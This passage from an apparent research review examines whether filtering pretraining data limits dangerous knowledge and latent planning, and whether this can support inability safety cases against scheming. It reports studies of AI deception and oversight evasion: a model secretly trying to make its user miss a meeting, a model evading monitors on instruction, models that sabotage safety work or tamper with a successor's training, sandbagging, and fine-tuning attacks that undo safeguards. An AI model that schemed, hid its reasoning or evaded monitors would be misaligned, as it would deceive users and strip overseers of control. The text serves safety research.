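To label individual tokens, they used features inside the language model Gemma 2 9B. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels, which needed little compute, and ran it over the pretraining data.

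The study tested two ways of filtering the marked tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the original.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size, because the filtered models improved more slowly on medical text than the unfiltered ones.

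The 7,000 figure is less certain than it looks. If training tokens rise in proportion to parameters, as they do in compute-optimal training, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The researchers therefore seem to have extrapolated the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest model they trained.

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made correct answers to common health questions 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a figure caption, and one model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

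Filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered scores on biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. For models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering lowered biology scores less than document filtering did. Very aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

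When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the filtering threshold, but then needs a larger model to recover the useful knowledge from the remaining text.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an "unlearning" method that disrupts a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. Filtering leaves a larger model further behind its unfiltered counterpart, but closing the gap takes a smaller share of its pretraining compute.

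The classifier detects text about medicine, but some of the text that makes a model better at medicine may contain no medical terms. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this limitation. It would be more serious for an ability such as planning, which has no subject matter of its own.

### Removing knowledge of biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models and targeted knowledge closer to a real danger. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark covering topics such as dual-use virology and the genetic modification of viruses. Its questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

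The filter has two stages. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two words from a blocklist, which includes words such as "pathogen". About 92% of pretraining documents passed this stage. In the second stage, a classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

The stronger of the two filters removed every document that the blocklist flagged, while the weaker one removed a flagged document only if the classifier also rejected it. In the final part of training, the stronger filter removed 9.4% of documents and the weaker one removed 5.0%, so the classifier passed nearly half of the documents that the blocklist flagged.

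Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

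The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps, but they still did much worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned no threat-related biology from those articles.

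This attack took only 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker would find it harder to get good text than to pay for the computation. The WMDP benchmarks and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and use it. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, but so could a person. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract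 at once.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, aiming to do more than leave them ignorant of the subject. This was not clearly better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess. *DETER* (2026) explores using the excluded text to make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject later.

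### Broad domains and narrow behaviours

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, filtering seems to work better on "broad domains of knowledge" than on narrower behaviours. The report cites *Deep Ignorance* on broad domains and two other papers from 2025 on narrower behaviours.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and others, concerns toxic text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this paper and a similar one by Pratyush Maini and others found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the Maini study and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

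The other paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, by Boyi Wei and others, is about models of biological data such as genomes. Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering does not produce durable safeguards for niche scientific topics, which are still knowledge rather than behaviour.

The report therefore distinguishes broad subjects from narrow ones, and knowledge from behaviour. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also distinguishes complex harmful behaviours, such as helping to develop weapons, from simpler ones, such as writing offensive text.

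O'Brien and colleagues favour the view that filtering removes knowledge more effectively than behaviour. They speculate that this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove nearly all their sources. A model does not need precise facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it may even need some exposure to toxic text to recognise and avoid it.

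This fits the results on toxicity but does not explain why filtering would fail on a niche scientific topic. Perhaps the model can work out much of a small topic from related material that the filter leaves in. *Deep Ignorance* also had a fairly narrow target, but its blocklist removed a great deal of the surrounding biology. Rathi and Radford's medical results are a clearer case of filtering working on a whole domain.

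The filter's design also matters. Casper and colleagues note that an attempt to filter data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. They can't compare it precisely with the successful cases because developers often don't say how much data they removed.

### Changing what a model tends to do

A model can fail to give dangerous instructions because it lacks the knowledge or because it tends to refuse. Fine-tuning on a few examples can often reverse a refusal, since the model still has the knowledge, but if the knowledge is missing, someone has to supply it. Capabilities and dispositions also require different tests. Testers measure what a model can do by trying to get its best performance, and measure its dispositions by giving it several options and recording which it chooses.

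*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI shapes a model's dispositions. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model that learns to predict such text might behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one version's training data, which removed about 9% of it. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly.

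The models then received 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, similar scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
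| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. A model choosing at random would make the harmful choice half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% rate may reflect the lack of a strong preference more than a preference for harm. If so, the good examples gave the model a preference it had mostly lacked.

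The effect persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferred answers. When a prompt then asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%. The timing of the good examples made little difference. Without that prompt, the rate was 13.2% when they had appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they came only at the end. But the model that had seen extra bad conduct also behaved better than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning corrects a tendency more easily when the model has a clear representation of it.

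Filtering out discussion of AI barely changed the model's average score on seven ability tests, which was 48%, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. Adding good examples throughout pretraining lowered the average to 45%, and scores on school science and everyday physical reasoning each fell 11 points. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Tice and colleagues measured which of two short descriptions a model prefers, and their models were too weak to carry out the plans described. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of the training of leading models and could weaken or override a tendency learned earlier in training.

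Gaps in a model's knowledge can also affect its dispositions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model with medical tokens removed learned this well, and refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### What developers disclose

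The clearest examples of filtering for a specific danger come from biology. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, but there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of those abilities the filter removed.

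O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers of general language models, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

Reflection's 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*, which documents its open-weight model Beam, describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves filtering for particular harms to future work. Reflection did test the finished model for risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It relies on training after pretraining to limit harmful answers, and the model declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests. O'Brien and colleagues found this kind of defence the easiest to undo, and anyone can download Beam and fine-tune it.

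Filtering also has a commercial cost. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies the removal of low-quality text and finds that large models with enough training do best with no filter, because they can learn something even from poor data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls filtering an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge but warns that experiments with it are expensive and slow.

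The conflict is greatest for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders use the same programming skills. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Reflection built Beam largely for programming, so filtering out enough code to make it bad at hacking would probably also make it bad at the work it was built for.

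## Whether data curation can support a safety case about planning

A developer that filters virology out of its training data can argue that its model doesn't know enough to help with a biological weapon. To make the same kind of argument about planning, the developer would have to show that changing the data leaves a model unable to plan well enough to cause serious harm.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

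A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method from other industries to AI. They describe four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not do so even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. In their analogy, the model is a robber who might steal a diamond, and an inability argument would be that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet.

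To make an inability argument, a team lists the ways a model could cause the harm and designs safe "proxy tasks" that any model capable of causing it should pass. The team then fine-tunes the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. It must also argue that fine-tuning brings out the model's full ability, that the model won't gain the ability while in use, and that the list has no serious gaps. To support the claim about gaps, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model's planning, since a poor planner is less likely to find a strategy the team missed.

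Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply this to scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. By "strategically" they mean that the system carries out complex plans with several steps. They split the risk into three factors:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

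An inability argument can target the first factor. Suppose the three factors are 50%, 10% and 10%, for a total risk of 0.5%. Halving the chance that the model can scheme would lower the total to 0.25%, still above the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit. (The three factors are invented, and Balesni and colleagues warn that real estimates would probably be badly calibrated.)

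### Why unwritten planning matters

Balesni and colleagues classify scheming by how easily an observer could detect the reasoning behind it. A model might state its intentions openly, disguise them in its written reasoning, or work them out where an observer can't see, for example entirely in its activations. They consider hidden reasoning a feature of the most worrying forms of scheming. Hanna and Ameisen cite the same concern as a reason to study latent planning.

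Hidden reasoning also weakens the tests. A model could fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A monitor may catch this if the model has to write out its decision to fail. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought nobody could yet make a convincing case that monitoring would work on a model that doesn't have to write it out.

A safety case about planning depends partly on how many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them down. Clymer and colleagues thought that the models of early 2024 were not far from being able to scheme within a single forward pass. They expected those models to have more trouble telling a real opportunity from a trap set by the developer, because this could take several steps of logic.

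### A published case and its reviewers

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues present a full inability case from Google DeepMind. They argue that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has a basic awareness of its own situation and can evade oversight as well as the best humans. They wrote 11 tests of awareness and five of stealth. The case holds if a model passes fewer than nine awareness tests or fewer than four stealth tests. Models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed three awareness tests and two stealth tests.

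In one stealth test, the model acts as an assistant that secretly tries to make its user miss a meeting. No model succeeded in 50 attempts. Most found the email about the meeting, and two worked out that they should delete it, but none sent a fake reply or removed the evidence from the log. The models understood the situation but did not carry out a complete plan. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, similarly found that covert actions by the models it examined were mostly reactive, and it saw no sign that these models were pursuing longer-term goals of their own.

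In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise the clarity of the argument but dispute its premise about stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though nobody had planned or hidden anything. A model with access to critical systems might likewise do great damage without planning well. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which the developer is working to build. They want such a case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

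### What an argument from training data would need

The DeepMind case relies on tests of finished models. In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues mention that a safety case could instead argue from how a system was built. For example, anyone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can tell without running a test that it can't process audio. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would call this a causal argument.

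A causal argument about planning and training data needs five premises:

1. Developers can measure the planning ability that matters.
2. That ability depends on an identifiable part of the training data.
3. Changing that part lowers the ability in a full-size model.
4. The reduction survives reinforcement learning, tools and written reasoning.
5. The useful abilities lost along with it are an acceptable price.

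All five have to be true for the argument to hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33%.

### Measuring the ability

Existing tests mostly measure latent planning only a few words ahead, while a dangerous plan might involve dozens of decisions. The tests also give conflicting results about which models plan at all, so anyone making a safety case would have to specify which test to rely on and what score is low enough.

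Failing to find a plan in a model's activations is weak evidence that there is none, because the tools can miss it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

Behaviour is easier to test, using problems that have a known number of dependent steps and forbidding written reasoning. Such tests may suit the main defence against sandbagging, which is to fine-tune the model on correct answers to very similar questions. Balesni and colleagues explain that this defence relies on the training and test questions coming from the same distribution. That is easy to arrange for questions with a single short answer but hard for tasks that take many actions, because each action changes what the model sees next. However, a puzzle with a one-word answer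 is unlike a real opportunity to deceive someone.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this has become more common.

### Finding the data responsible

This premise has the least support, since no published experiment has varied the share of code in pretraining and then measured latent planning. The nearest results are from Shinnick and colleagues on stacks and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues on path-finding. Both come from small models, and they suggest that the task matters more than whether the data is formal. Code and mathematics may therefore be the wrong category of data to remove.

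Planning also has no subject matter for a filter to detect. A model may learn to anticipate what comes later from detective stories or assembly instructions as well as from code, and it could easily learn from ordinary prose to choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. A scheming model would need to know about motives and concealment, and it is more likely to learn about them from fiction, history and journalism than from Python.

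According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it is still uncertain how particular properties of data give rise to new abilities in large models. Barez and colleagues describe the general problem that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

### From small models to full-size ones

Even if an ablation in a small model identified the data responsible for planning, removing that data might not have the same effect in a large model. Latent planning grows with scale, so an ablation can't reduce planning in a model too small to plan. A larger model may also learn to plan from the small amount of relevant data left after filtering, even if a smaller model would need much more.

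Balesni and colleagues discuss a related problem with predicting a model's abilities from a series of smaller models. Such predictions assume that abilities change smoothly with size and that the models differ only in size. Developers rarely keep everything else fixed, and the effect of a data source can reverse as models get larger, as it did in *The Magic Correlations*.

Some evidence, however, suggests that data curation works better in larger models. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. This result may not apply to planning, because medical facts appear mainly in medical text, while practice at planning could come from almost any kind of text.

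### How much a developer would have to remove

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which 15%, or 1.5 trillion, are code and mathematics. To cut these to 0.1% of the original total, or 10 billion tokens, a developer would have to remove 1.49 trillion of them, about 99.3%.

| Code and mathematics left | Share of original corpus | Share of code and mathematics removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 1% | 93.3% |
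| 10 billion tokens | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.01% | 99.93% |

A filter that caught 99% of the code and mathematics would still leave 15 billion tokens of it and miss the 0.1% target. Code and calculations also appear in the middle of ordinary web pages, so a strict filter would remove other text too. If it wrongly removed 5% of the 8.5 trillion tokens of other text, the developer would lose 425 billion tokens.

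The 0.1% figure is an illustration, not a safety threshold. It comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained small models on procedural data before any ordinary text and found that very small amounts improved later learning. Shinnick and colleagues report that abstract data is far less effective when mixed with language, and most code in a real corpus is mixed in this way. A developer might therefore be able to leave in much more than 0.1%.

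The developer might also have to leave much less code and mathematics in the data. The smallest dose that Jiang and colleagues found effective was 2.1 million tokens. If the number of tokens matters rather than their share, 10 billion is almost 5,000 times too many, and the developer could keep only about one in 700,000 of the original code and mathematics tokens. Nobody has measured a dose below which planning fails to develop, or shown that there is one.

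### Later training, tools and written reasoning

A model that has lost an ability in pretraining may regain it later. Reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into longer sequences than the model could manage before, and it often uses programming and mathematics problems because software can check the answers. A developer that removed code from pretraining and then trained the model on millions of its own attempts at coding tasks would restore much of what it removed. Fine-tuning can also help, as it did when small models learned to follow four links without writing out the steps.

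Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is a less obvious way for a model to gain an ability that data curation was meant to prevent. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained two versions of Beam from the same pretrained model, one for general ability and one for safety, and distilled both into the final model. Cutting data from that shared pretraining would have affected both teachers. But a teacher built from an uncurated model could have passed on the missing ability. The same could happen if another model wrote the worked solutions used in pretraining.

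A model that can't plan internally can still write out a plan or run a program that searches for one, so a safety case can't claim that the model is unable to plan at all. It could make the narrower, more plausible claim that the model can't carry out a long plan without leaving text that people can read. But this makes the model safe only if someone reads the text and can stop the plan. Later training could also teach the model to do the written steps internally, in which case the narrower claim might no longer hold.

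The premise holds only if a developer repeats the tests after every stage of training and after any fine-tuning by customers. A developer that releases open weights cannot control that fine-tuning. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted long fine-tuning, but this result may not carry over to planning, because puzzles and programs that exercise planning are much easier to obtain than the biology data those models lacked.

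### What the model would lose

Programming is one of the main uses of current models, so leaving code out of pretraining would directly make the product worse, and a competitor could keep it in.

Clymer and colleagues judge that removing knowledge, by filtering or by later "unlearning", could offer weak to moderate support for a safety case. They can imagine a developer erasing facts about biological weapons, but they doubt that one could erase skills such as persuasion without also harming general reasoning. They conclude that erasing knowledge needs support from other arguments. Planning looks more like persuasion than like a set of facts, so the same doubt probably applies to it.

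The loss of capability would be acceptable if curation removed only unwritten planning. A model that had to write out its plans could still do most of the same work, though it would be slower and more expensive to run. But nobody has yet found data that teaches unwritten planning without also helping models plan in writing. It is also unclear whether models can do without unwritten planning, since a coding assistant that can't anticipate the next few lines may write worse code.

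### Less drastic options

**Choosing the type and timing of formal data.** A developer could keep its code and leave out data meant mainly to train computation that the model doesn't write out, such as a stack warm-up. It would lose little by doing so. Shinnick and colleagues found that such data no longer helped when added at the end of training, so a developer that wanted it for another reason could add it then. Worked solutions may encourage a model to write out its steps, but no experiment shows that they reduce its ability to solve problems without writing them out.

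Before a large run, a developer could train two smaller models that differ only in their formal data and compare how many reasoning steps each can do without writing them out. The models must be large enough to plan. Training two models with 14 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5 × 10²² operations in total, or roughly 0.1% of the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model. Such short runs might end before planning appears, so a negative result would need to be checked with a longer run. The developer should apply the same reinforcement learning to both models, since later training can change which mixture looks better.

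Outsiders can't check a safety argument based on training data without knowing what the data was, and few developers report their mixtures in full. A useful record would give the share of each type of data at each training stage, the tasks used in reinforcement learning and the source of any text written by other models. Such records would also let researchers compare planning across models, though less rigorously than an ablation would.

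Developers could train separate models for separate uses, since a model that sorts customer emails doesn't need to write software. Balesni and colleagues note that an inability argument can be limited to one setting, such as one where the model only assigns labels and has no space to write. Curation could strengthen such an argument without removing abilities the model needs. But several of their threat scenarios involve models that do AI research inside the company that built them, where a model might sabotage safety work or tamper with its successor's training data. That research is mostly programming, so even with separate models, curation would be ruled out for the uses that pose the greatest danger.

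### The case for trying it anyway

Supporters of curation could reply that it need only be one part of a safety case. Developers already combine several imperfect safeguards, most of which act after pretraining, when the ability is present and has to be suppressed. Rathi and Radford argue for shaping abilities during pretraining instead, and cite O'Brien and colleagues' finding that data filtering withstood hostile fine-tuning about ten times as well as the best safeguards applied after pretraining.

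Even a modest reduction in how far a model can plan internally could help if it widened what Clymer and colleagues call the margin of safety, the distance between what a model can do and what would make it dangerous. Suppose a harmful plan takes 12 dependent steps and a model can manage eight without writing them out. Curation that lowered the model's limit to five would give the developer more warning as later models improved. The developer would not need to know why curation worked if the reduction appeared consistently in comparisons of matched models.

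This is a good reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't yet justify relying on curation, because nobody has measured even the modest reduction. A small effect could also do harm if a developer felt reassured by it and relaxed other safeguards.

### Architecture and direct measurement

Developers have two other ways to argue that a model can't do much planning out of sight.

| Approach | When the evidence is available | What it can show | Main weakness |
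|---|---|---|---|
| Curating data | After matched tests, before the full run | That a model is less likely to learn unwritten planning | No test has yet shown this |
| Limiting depth | Before training | A ceiling on dependent steps between written tokens | The ceiling may be far above what a harmful plan needs |
| Measuring planning | During and after training | How many steps the model manages on the tests | The model may do better outside the tests |

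An advantage of limiting depth is that later training can't undo the limit unless the architecture changes. Anyone with the design can check the model's depth, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that a company can know it before deciding whether to train the model. The limit also need not rule out every efficient design, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts models, which many developers use to save compute, are probably shallower than dense ones.

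The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer, other things being equal, architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability offers similar insight. It also recommends that they report the results of standard monitorability tests in their model cards once such tests exist. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish depth, which is less demanding than limiting it but would let outsiders see when a company had changed its approach.

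OpenAI's Astra shows why disclosure matters. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to, but was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the decrease is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. A change in the training mixture could also have contributed. OpenAI has published neither the architecture nor the mixture, so outsiders can't tell how much either mattered.

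Direct measurement should come first, because it works whatever the cause and curation can't be judged without it. A developer could test every checkpoint, without written reasoning, on problems that need one to twenty dependent steps, and publish the number of steps at which accuracy drops below a fixed level. If that number rose sharply between two models of the same depth, the training data would be one of the first things to check.
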